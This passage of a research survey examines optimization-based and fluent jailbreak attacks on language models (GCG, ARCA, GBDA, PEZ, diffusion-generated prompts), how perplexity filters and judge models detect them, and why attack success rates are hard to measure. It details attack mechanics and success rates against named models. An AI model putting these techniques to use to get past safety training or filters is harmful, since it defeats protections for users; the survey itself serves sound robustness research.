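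Another way to produce fluent attacks is to search the model's continuous internal representations instead of searching over text. *LARGO* (2025) describes an optimizer that does this and then has the model turn the result into ordinary words. With ten requests for training and 200 for testing, its suffixes had higher success rates and lower perplexity than GCG's. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports natural phrases averaging 3.16 tokens that never triggered the perplexity filter and still worked after paraphrasing. Fluency alone did not ensure that an attack would survive paraphrasing, since the success rate of COLD-Attack, an earlier fluent attack with 20-token suffixes, fell to 4 percent.

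Detectors have improved too, but modestly. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, track how uncertain the model is about each next token and raise an alarm when the uncertainty stays above its usual level for long enough. They compared 1,012 attack prompts with 1,012 harmless ones chosen to have similar perplexity, so a threshold on overall perplexity did no better than chance. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 on six models. The best windowed perplexity filters scored 0.74 to 0.83, and flagging every prompt would score 0.67. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test an attack designed to evade the new detector.

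If an attack rewords the request in ordinary language, perplexity may not help detect it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 such prompts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them succeeded. Checking the model's answer works better against these attacks. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a safety classifier that read the replies reduced the success rates of three attacks from 54, 65 and 77 percent to 6, 9 and 18 percent. The classifier protects the model by recognising harmful content, so it would work the same way if text were easy to search.

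The hardest result for this view comes from an attack that does very little searching. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of only adding the next one. The attacker fixes the harmful reply and has the model fill in a prompt that could have come before it. If a share $q$ of these prompts work on the target, the chance that at least one of $N$ works is

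$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If 0.2 percent of prompts work, trying 2,000 per request, as in the main experiment, gives a 98 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The prompts were about as likely as ordinary text, and the attack created them without using the target model. They succeeded on 88 percent of requests against an adversarially trained version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 1 percent for GCG. With 100 prompts per request, they succeeded on 53 percent against GPT-5, compared with 4 percent for GCG suffixes computed on another model.

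Text from a language model beat discrete optimization by a wide margin, the reverse of the ranking Boreiko and colleagues found. Generating the prompts also took orders of magnitude less computation than the other optimized attacks, which weakens the argument that text attacks require too much computation. However, that comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the target on each prompt, and one harmful reply among 2,000 counted as a success, which gives the automated judge many chances to make a mistake. Defenders can use the same prompts for adversarial training, and according to the paper, later work that did so substantially reduced the attack's success.

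## The view that current measurements cannot settle the question

Both arguments so far rely on attack success rates. Some researchers think these rates are too unreliable to show whether attacks are weak or models are robust.

Two position papers made this case in early 2025. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argued that research on language models risked repeating the mistakes of image research, with vaguer goals and tests that were harder to reproduce. A few weeks later, in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) went through each stage of a typical test and measured how much some choices could shift the result. Four researchers co-wrote both papers.

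Schwinn and colleagues lean toward one of the other two views, since they call current automated attacks weak and think that testing with them overstates robustness. But they also point out that text researchers cannot rely on one of the warning signs from image research, where the failure of an attack with no limit on its changes suggests a faulty test. Automated attacks on chat models normally have no such limit and often fail anyway, so a failure does not show that the test is faulty.

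Mistakes in judging success can push the rate in either direction. Suppose an attack really succeeds on a share $p$ of requests. The judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures. The published rate is then

$$m = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

A published attack success rate of 14 percent could come from a true rate of 5 percent if the judge detects 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 10 percent of failures. It could also come from a true rate of 50 percent if the judge detects 26 percent of successes and wrongly flags 2 percent of failures.

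### Refusal phrases and word lists

Early studies often counted a reply as a successful attack unless it began with a listed refusal phrase. This method is simple and reproducible, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a model can avoid the listed phrases and still provide nothing useful.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, measured the difference between not refusing and complying. The study disguised each of 100 harmful requests in nine published ways and sent the 900 prompts to Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the replies into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. It classified 16.9 percent of the replies as compliant and 52.0 percent as something other than a refusal, so counting every non-refusal as a success would have roughly tripled the success rate. For the 100 prompts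 that encoded or obscured the request, Gemini classified 99 replies as non-refusals but none as compliant.

Searching replies for listed words has a similar weakness. Carlini and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and noticed fewer than ten doubtful cases, including the joking reply they described. These errors made the attacks look more successful than they were, and the attacks still mostly failed, so the errors do not undermine the conclusion that the attacks found little.

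### Judge models

Researchers now mostly use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4 for this and also read the replies themselves. They noticed a significant number of false positives only on Claude 2.1, so the true success rate there was probably lower than the official 100 percent after up to 100 restarts.

A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another can create an apparent difference between them. Beyer and colleagues re-examined Guan and colleagues' 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their reading of the published chart, an automated judge rated o1 safe on about 88 percent of 313 harmful requests and Claude on 79 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000 if the models were equally safe. When people checked the replies, the figures were 92 and 90 percent,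 and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on the same 596 replies and found errors in both directions. One judge was a classifier that the makers of HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to judge the replies. Human labellers considered 45 percent of the replies harmful. The last column of the table is derived from Gao's other figures.

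| Judge | Harmful replies it recognised | Flagged replies that were harmful | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

Gao did not tune the prompts for the general-purpose models, which may explain some of their misses. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's makers assembled these replies to validate it.

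Bin Safi found even larger differences by giving the same 900 replies to eight judges. The share they marked as compliant ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 percent. One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, marked none of another model's 900 replies as compliant. It still agreed with Gemini on 78.0 percent of them, mainly because Gemini classed 71.6 percent as refusals. Many of the prompts asked for harmful content as fiction or history, and the small judges tended to classify answers to these as evasions. Without the three smallest judges, the highest compliance rate was at most 2.8 times the lowest.

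The instructions given to a judge probably matter too. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) also used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, but asked it only for a success-or-failure verdict, and they recorded success rates as high as 100 percent.

### How far judges agree with people

Estimates of how well judges match human labels vary widely. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges from earlier research were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Combining them did not solve the problem, because on some requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Mu compared six judging methods on two other labelled sets, and the best matched the human labels on 92.3 and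 95.2 percent of replies.

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excludes most obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and keeps the false alarms that judges may share. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45 percent on one part of this sample, but 88.3 percent on Mu's first set, which included refusals, and 90.1 percent in Gao's test. The near-chance figure therefore does not describe judges in general, but it is still relevant to published successes, which are all flagged replies. The sample cannot show how many real successes the first judge missed.

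Mu's results may somewhat overstate the performance of JADES, a method that splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its developers built one of the two labelled sets, although JADES came first on both.

A judge can be wrong about many replies and still give nearly the right success rate. On Mu's second set of 330 replies, one of the weaker methods wrongly counted about 30 as successes and missed about 18 of the 73 real ones. Its estimated success rate would have been 26 percent, close to the true 22 percent, because the errors partly cancelled.

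An automated judge's average accuracy can also hide differences between subjects and between models. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the automated verdicts matched human labels on 89.0 percent of 600 replies but missed 33 percent of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 percent of those in cybersecurity. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that one judge's agreement with people was especially low on replies from two of the five models tested.

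Attacks that make many attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 harmless replies. One many-attempt attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack according to the judge, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged replies that people found harmful. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request.

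### Samples, settings and budgets

Small samples would make success rates uncertain even if the judge were perfect. According to Beyer and colleagues, commonly used collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Small samples matter less when an effect is large. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 50 successes out of 50 for most of their models, which puts the true rate above about 93 percent, provided the judge was right.

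Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests, changing one detail at a time. The attack succeeded 77 percent of the time in their reference set-up, 85 percent with another version of the chat template, 71 percent with the model's weights stored less precisely, and 47 percent without a system prompt. With only 100 requests, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop to 47 percent is too large for that.

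A one-token mistake in the target string had almost as much effect. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token, invisible in the finished text. If the target string omits it, the optimizer has to suppress a token that the model would almost certainly write. GCG succeeded 91 percent of the time with the correct target and 63 percent with the incorrect one. A researcher who made this mistake would overestimate the model's robustness.

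Even a correctly written target can suit some models better than others. Nearly all of HarmBench's targets open with the same few words. Beyer and colleagues measured how likely each model was to begin a reply to a harmless request with those words, and the probability differed greatly between models. It was extremely low for several models with extra safety training, which can make those models look more robust than they are.

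Most tests also use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, while chat services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a model has a 1 percent chance of giving a harmful reply to some prompt, a greedy test will usually miss it, but a user who sends the prompt 100 times will probably get at least one such reply.

Researchers often compare attacks at different compute budgets, or at only one. At standard settings, PAIR requires about 60,000 model passes per request, plus judging, while GCG requires 256,000. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can reach significant success rates in far fewer steps, so its standard settings make it look less efficient than it is. Comparing success after a fixed number of steps can also mislead. On a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 without alignment training, Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded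 100 percent success within ten steps for GCG, PAIR and a set of hand-written templates, but GCG needed more than six times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the requests. Boreiko and colleagues found lower success rates under their threat model, which suggests that the choice of threat model matters too.

These errors can reverse the ranking of similar attacks or models. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5,269,564 replies and found that the success rates they gave differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 points for particular models. But such errors can hardly explain the largest changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 0 percent success on Llama 2 13B with a hand-written template and 100 percent after adding a search, using the same judge and the same 50 requests.

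### Goals that can be checked exactly

Schwinn and colleagues propose testing attacks on narrow goals that a program can check. A normal test needs a varied set of harmful requests, an indirect objective such as the target-string loss, and a judge, all of which can introduce errors. A word search can detect whether an attack made a model write a slur. An attack meant to raise the probability of a chosen harmless reply can be measured by that probability, without a judge.

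They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden string, which guarantees that a working input exists. The share $r$ of requests with a working input is then 1, so the success rate directly estimates $d$, the share of solvable cases that the attack solves. Ordinary failed attacks don't provide this estimate because $r$ is unknown.

The proposal assumes that attacks fail mainly because of their optimizers, and that researchers can improve the optimizers without first agreeing on what counts as harm. But how well an attack finds hidden strings may not predict how well it finds real jailbreaks, which could be easier or harder to find.

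Schwinn and colleagues raise the objection that simple goals may not reflect real harm. Some image defences that withstood small pixel changes failed against changes in colour or weather. Researchers got past most leading chat models by putting harmful requests in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Commercial systems also add filters and monitoring, which tests of the model alone leave out. If the goal were only to produce the word, a word search would correctly count the joking reply from 2023 as a success, but that goal is further from actual abuse. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want narrow tests to complement realistic ones.

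Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a more general objection, that research can advance despite poor measurements. Image generators improved rapidly even though the usual measures of their quality were biased and did not match human perception.

### The questions in dispute

The three views differ on four questions:

- Do harmful text inputs exist where attacks have failed? Carlini and colleagues expect that they do. Jain and colleagues can accept this, because their argument is about how hard such inputs are to find. For those who distrust the measurements, a low success rate cannot answer the question, and the judge may even have missed successes.
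- Does better search find these inputs? Carlini and colleagues conjectured that it may. Jain and colleagues agreed that a much better optimizer would remove most of the protection, but the attacks they tested fell well short of that. Schwinn and colleagues want to measure progress on problems with known solutions.
- Do defences survive attacks fitted to them? Nasr and colleagues bypassed all twelve that they tried, while the perplexity filter held up fairly well against the fitted attacks of 2023. Beyer and colleagues would want the same budget and a verified judge for each comparison.
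- Does the cost of an attack count as robustness? Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. If robustness means that no working input exists, however, a high cost only delays the attacker.

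## How the text attacks of 2018 to early 2023 worked and why they failed on chat models

In early 2023, Carlini and colleagues could choose between two kinds of text attack. One kind replaced tokens one at a time, using a gradient to choose the replacements. The other optimized a continuous stand-in for the text and converted the result to tokens. Researchers had built most of these attacks to fool classifiers or find useful prompts, and they often worked well for those purposes. Carlini and colleagues tried two attacks on chat-formatted models. The better one succeeded 61 percent of the time against a model with no alignment training, but only 8 percent of the time against an aligned one.

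### Swapping tokens

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four subjects. Let $a$ be the current character at some position, $b$ a possible replacement, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ their embeddings. The estimated effect of the swap on the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} \mathcal{L}$$

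This is the difference $g_b - g_a$ from the background section, written with embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. An attack with a target string needs swaps that lower the loss on that string, while Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for swaps that raised the classifier's loss on the correct subject.

For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, a single gradient estimates the effect of every swap, which would take 13,800 forward passes to measure exactly. The attack combines several swaps using a beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising versions of the text and extends each by one more swap at every step. It fooled the classifier 98 percent of the time, while the median accuracy of human readers fell by less than two percentage points on the altered stories.

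Replacing whole words was much harder. On a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues found working replacements for only 41 reviews, or 2 percent of those they tried. But they allowed only one or two replacements per review, and each new word had to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. The low success rate may reflect these rules more than the quality of the search.

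Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) dropped such rules in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and searched for a single short string that would cause the same error when added to any input. Their attack starts with a repeated common word, averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, and uses the swap formula to list the best candidates for each position. It then measures the candidates' loss and keeps the best. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. A six-token string also made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce racist text, even when an innocent user message followed the string. The attack only needed output similar to a set of racist examples, not an exact phrase.

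Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same search for a harmless purpose. *AutoPrompt* looks for prompts that reveal what a model has already learned. It shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates for one position, runs the model on the prompt with each token in place, and keeps the prompt that makes the correct answer most likely. With prompts found this way, the language model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4 percent accuracy, compared with 85.2 percent for a prompt written by hand. RoBERTa can fill in a blank anywhere in a text, but Shin and colleagues note that for models that generate text from left to right, the predicted token has to come at the end of the prompt.

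### Why the estimate misleads for large jumps

The swap formula is the first term of a Taylor series. If $\delta = e_b - e_a$ is the jump from one embedding to the other, the actual change in the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(e_a + \delta) - \mathcal{L}(e_a) = \delta^\top \nabla \mathcal{L} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The formula ignores everything after the first term. For a small step this hardly matters, but the second term grows with the square of the distance.

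Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, and the loss at position $e$ is $5 - 2e + 0.5e^2$. The gradient at 0 is $-2$. For a token at 1, the formula predicts a change of $-2$, and the actual change is $-1.5$. For a token at 6, the formula predicts a change of $-12$, but the loss rises by 6. The second token is six times as far away, and the error is 36 times as large. An attack that relied on the formula would choose the token at 6, even though the predicted loss there is $-7$ and a negative log probability can't be below zero.

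Wallace and colleagues found that measuring the actual loss of more candidates greatly improved their results, which suggests the top-ranked swap was often not the best. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that models handle badly, instead considers only tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is most accurate.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well the gradient estimates the effect of swapping a token. They were searching for prompts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. When they tried swaps from among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over these ranks, though the largest gains were concentrated near the top. When they instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common among tokens with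 favorable estimates. The gradient is therefore informative but noisy. Its estimates were also too low for some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. Their objective was not a target string, so the pattern may differ for attacks on chat models.

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the estimate itself. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), updates one position at a time and leaves the others fixed:

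1. Put each of $k$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in the position and compute the gradient for each.
2. Average the gradients and use the average to score every token in the vocabulary.
3. Run the model on the tokens with the best scores and keep the one with the best actual result.
4. Move to the next position, and continue until the model produces the target or the steps run out.

For a fixed target string, the score of a token $b$ in the second step is

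$$\hat{s}(b) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_b^\top \nabla_{e_{v_j}} \mathcal{L}$$

and a low score is good. HotFlip and AutoPrompt measure the slope only at the current token. Jones and colleagues conjecture that an average over random tokens is less noisy and describes the loss better over long distances. (ARCA can also search for the prompt and the output together, in which case it calculates part of the score exactly.)

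The ARCA experiments used GPT-2, with toxic comments of one to three tokens as targets and prompts of two to eight tokens. The attack controlled the whole prompt. Because some targets may be impossible to produce, a second success rate counted only the targets that at least one run of any method had reached. For three-token targets, this rate was 58 percent for ARCA and 29 percent for AutoPrompt. ARCA's averaging accounts for the difference, since the two methods are otherwise the same when the target is fixed.

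These rates are an early estimate of $d$, the share of solvable cases that an attack solves. They are probably too high, because they leave out targets that had a working prompt but that no run reached. Even with full control of the prompt and a model with no alignment training, a typical ARCA run still missed about two in five of the three-token targets that another run or method had reached.

### Optimizing a continuous stand-in

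The other kind of attack makes the text continuous, so that ordinary gradient descent applies. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) did this in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* by searching for a probability distribution over texts. Their attack, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), stores a score $\Theta_{ij}$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary at every position $i$, and converts the scores at each position into probabilities $\pi_i$. Instead of the embedding of one token, the model receives a weighted average of all of them:

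$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j)$$

This average changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust them. At the end, the attack draws tokens according to the probabilities and tests the resulting text.

Conversion to tokens can destroy the solution. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, red, green and blue, and each embedding has two coordinates $(x, y)$. The prompt is a single token, and its target-string loss is

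$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = 0.1 + 2(x - 2)^2 + 0.1\,y^2$$

| Prompt | Embedding | Loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | 8.1 | 0.03% |
| green | (4, 0) | 8.1 | 0.03% |
| blue | (2, 3) | 1.0 | 37% |
| half red, half green | (2, 0) | 0.1 | 90% |

An optimizer that can choose any mixture of tokens will settle on half red and half green, which makes the target very likely. But a prompt must consist of whole tokens. Sampling from the mixture or rounding to the nearest embedding gives red or green, and either token alone almost never produces the target. Blue would have worked much better, but it has no share in the mixture and is further from the optimum than the other two.

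GBDA also has more difficulty with longer prompts, because it draws the token for each position separately. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work, and the two words possible at each position are equally likely, half the draws will be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

Guo and colleagues reduce the gap between mixtures and tokens by adding random noise $u_{ij}$ during the optimization, a technique called the Gumbel-softmax:

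$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + u_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + u_{iv})/T\big)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how evenly the weight in each mixture is shared among tokens. A low temperature keeps each mixture close to a single token, and a high one makes the loss smoother. Some texts will still fail even when the optimization has succeeded, so the attacker draws texts repeatedly until finding one that works or reaching a limit.

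The text attacks of this period were good enough to fool classifiers. One of them, GBDA, cut the accuracy of a news classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, to 2.5 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for the best earlier attack. Any wrong label counted as a success, so many different texts could work. An attack on a chat model has to make the model produce a particular string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a three-token target is one of about $3 \times 10^{13}$ possible strings.

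In the GPT-2 test by Jones and colleagues, GBDA reached only 4 percent of the three-token targets that at least one method reached. The researchers took GBDA's most probable token at each position instead of sampling many texts, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the optimization closer to real tokens. PEZ, their algorithm in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps a continuous copy $P$ of the prompt. At each step it rounds $P$ to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the continuous copy:

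$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma \, \nabla \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(P)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}$ does the rounding. Small changes can build up in $P$ over many steps until the nearest token changes, and the loss is always computed on text someone could type.

PEZ can still get stuck. If it starts at red in the three-token example with a step size of 0.1, the gradient there moves the continuous copy to the right by 0.8 per step. After three steps the copy is at $x = 2.4$ and the nearest token is green. The gradient at green moves the copy back to 1.6, where the nearest token is red again. PEZ then alternates between red and green indefinitely and never tries blue.

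Wen and colleagues built PEZ to find prompts for image generators and for classification. On film reviews, GPT-2 was about 88 percent accurate with PEZ's prompts and 93 percent accurate with a continuous prompt that was never converted to text. Conversion lowered accuracy by only about five points because a somewhat worse prompt still classifies most reviews correctly.

The text nearest to a continuous prompt can also be unrelated to what the prompt does, even when the prompt works well. For *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) chose 62 irrelevant texts and searched for continuous prompts that solved a classification task but rounded to one of those texts. On most of the five tasks, they matched at least 94 percent of the chosen text while losing less than about 2 percent of the accuracy. They searched for such prompts deliberately, so the results don't show how often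 rounding ruins a prompt found in the ordinary way.

### The attacks on chat models

Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA on three models. GPT-2 had neither chat nor alignment training. LLaMA, from Meta, had no alignment training. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA that its developers had fine-tuned into a chat assistant. (The link the paper gives for Vicuna leads to StableVicuna, a related model trained with RLHF.)

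Each test case began with a harmless conversation cut off after a random number of turns. The conversations came from Open Assistant, a dataset of exchanges between a person and an assistant. The target was a toxic phrase of one to three tokens from the collection that Jones and colleagues used. The attack could add up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. In both cases, the marker that opens the assistant's turn came after everything the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

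| Attack | Position of the attack text | GPT-2 | LLaMA | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | After the question | 84% | 61% | 8% |
| GBDA | After the question | 16% | 10% | 1% |
| ARCA | Before the question | 67% | 2% | 6% |
| GBDA | Before the question | 12% | 1% | 0% |

The marker matters because the last few tokens strongly affect what a language model writes next. An attacker who controls the text right up to the output can begin a phrase that the model completes, for example by ending the prompt with "New" to make it write "York". In a chat, the marker comes between the two words and indicates that someone else is now speaking, so the most likely next token is the start of a reply. The attacker then has to find text that makes "York" a likely first word of that reply.

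Moving the attack text in front of the question puts even more fixed tokens between the attack and the model's reply. This alone cut ARCA's success rate on LLaMA from 61 to 2 percent. The drop on GPT-2 was much smaller, from 84 to 67 percent. GPT-2 had no training on chats and may have treated the chat marker as ordinary text.

Carlini and colleagues also compare their results with the earlier test by Jones and colleagues, where ARCA succeeded on GPT-2 less than 40 percent of the time even though it controlled every token before the output. They argue that the markers made the attacks even less successful. But their 84 percent on GPT-2 is more than twice as high, which doesn't fit that argument. The tests also differ in that Carlini and colleagues allowed 30 tokens instead of at most eight and accepted the phrase anywhere in the reply. The comparison between positions on the same model is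 better evidence that distance makes the attack harder.

### What the drop from 61 to 8 percent can show

The difference between LLaMA and Vicuna looks like a success for alignment. Vicuna is derived from LLaMA, and both were tested with the same attack, kind of target and token limit. The two rates have reported uncertainties of 6 and 2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Carlini and colleagues accept that alignment training was an effective defence against the attacks they tested.

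Some of that protection may have come from chat training. A model trained on conversations is likely to give a polite answer after the marker, even if it was never trained to avoid toxic language. The paper describes LLaMA as trained to chat with users, but Meta released it as a general-purpose language model. The experiment has no model with chat training alone, so it cannot separate the effect of chat training from the effect of training against toxic language.

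A larger problem is that alignment can defeat a weak search without removing the inputs that would work. Suppose an attack can lower the target-string loss by 9 within its step limit. If the target starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, its loss is 9.2, and the attack lowers it to 0.2, a probability of about 82 percent. If alignment training then makes the target 10,000 times less likely, the loss starts at 18.4 and ends at 9.4, so the probability is still below 1 in 10,000 and the attack fails. A search that could lower the loss by 18 might succeed on both models. In the earlier notation, training may have reduced $d$ and left $r$, the share of requests for which a working input exists, almost unchanged.

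The rest of the table makes this explanation more plausible. With the attack text before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna. LLaMA had no training to refuse or to avoid toxic phrases, so ARCA's 2 percent success rate on it is hard to explain as robustness. Hardly any working inputs may exist at that distance, but a simpler explanation is that the search performs badly when it cannot control the nearby text.

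GBDA's results show how a weak attack can make a model look robust. With the text after the question, GBDA succeeded on 10 percent of LLaMA cases and ARCA on 61 percent. Working inputs therefore existed in at least 61 percent of cases, and GBDA found them in at most about one solvable case in six. Someone who had run only GBDA might have concluded that LLaMA resisted nine attacks in ten.

No third, stronger attack was available to check ARCA's 8 percent result against Vicuna in the same way, so Carlini and colleagues ran both attacks on problems they knew had a solution.

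## Testing an attack on problems known to have a solution

A known-answer test is a set of cases in which a working input certainly exists, so any failure to find one is due to the attack. An attack's success rate on these cases directly estimates $d$, the share of solvable cases that it solves. The idea comes from research on images, where researchers made sure that an answer existed by either altering the model or searching a small space thoroughly enough to find one.

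### Planting an adversarial image

For each test image, Zimmermann and colleagues altered the defended classifier by replacing its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. They made random changes to the image, some well inside the permitted range and some exactly at its limit, and trained the new last layer to give the two groups different labels. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every image at the limit is an adversarial example, because a permitted change has flipped the label. They skipped test images for which the separation was imperfect. They then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the altered classifiers and required it to succeed at least 95 percent of the time.

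Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it for eleven of them. One of these attacks found an adversarial image in only 4 percent of cases, although every case had one. The evaluation code had a bug that let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded in every case. It also reduced the accuracy of the real defence, which nobody had broken before, from a reported 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less.

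Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the code directed it away from the classifier's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this bug because the altered classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, and random guesses succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend always checking how hard the test is by making about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries.

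An attack could fail the test and still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also scored below 95 percent. If an attack fails a known-answer test, its successes on a real model still count, but its failures are not good evidence that the model is robust.

### Searching a small space thoroughly

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, left the model unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, too many to search exhaustively, so they altered each image along only one to six directions and tested a grid of up to about half a million points per image. They also tested random points and ran projected gradient descent within the same directions. If the grid contains an adversarial image but gradient descent finds none, the gradient is probably misleading.

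On an undefended classifier, gradient descent with ten random starts succeeded on essentially every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. Lucas and colleagues then tested k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that makes the loss jump as the image changes. Gradient descent succeeded on 63 percent of the vulnerable images with one start and 91 percent with twenty, compared with 95 percent for the grid. With six directions, gradient descent with twenty starts succeeded on 83 percent and the grid on 100 percent. The defence made adversarial images harder to find but did not remove them.

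This method needs no change to the model, but it only compares attacks within a small subset of the possible images. It suits text better because token sequences are already discrete, so a program can list or sample them.

### The GPT-2 test cases

Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build cases for GPT-2:

1. Take a text prefix from Wikipedia. It stays fixed at the end of the prompt, and the model continues it.
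2. Put a sequence of $N$ tokens in front of the prefix and record what GPT-2 writes next. Do this for every possible sequence or, if there are too many, for a million random ones.
3. Choose the output that is least likely across all these sequences as the target.
4. Ask the attack for any $N$ tokens that produce this target when placed in front of the prefix.

Their example is the prefix "Barack", after which GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model will probably write "]" instead. The closing bracket is therefore a rare target that some input is known to produce. The attack succeeds if it finds this text or any other that makes GPT-2 write "]" after "Barack".

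They built eight sets of cases that differed in target length and in the number of tokens the attacker controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20). GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the shortest cases, with about 2.5 billion possible two-token sequences, required sampling. They fixed the target's prevalence (how often it appears after the prefix) at one in a million. They also gave the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as the original case, which allows more solutions but enlarges the search space.

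| Tokens the attack controls | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as in the original case | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100 percent because the test includes only targets that brute force had already reached. ARCA missed nearly nine in ten of these targets, and still missed about seven in ten when it controlled up to 200 tokens.

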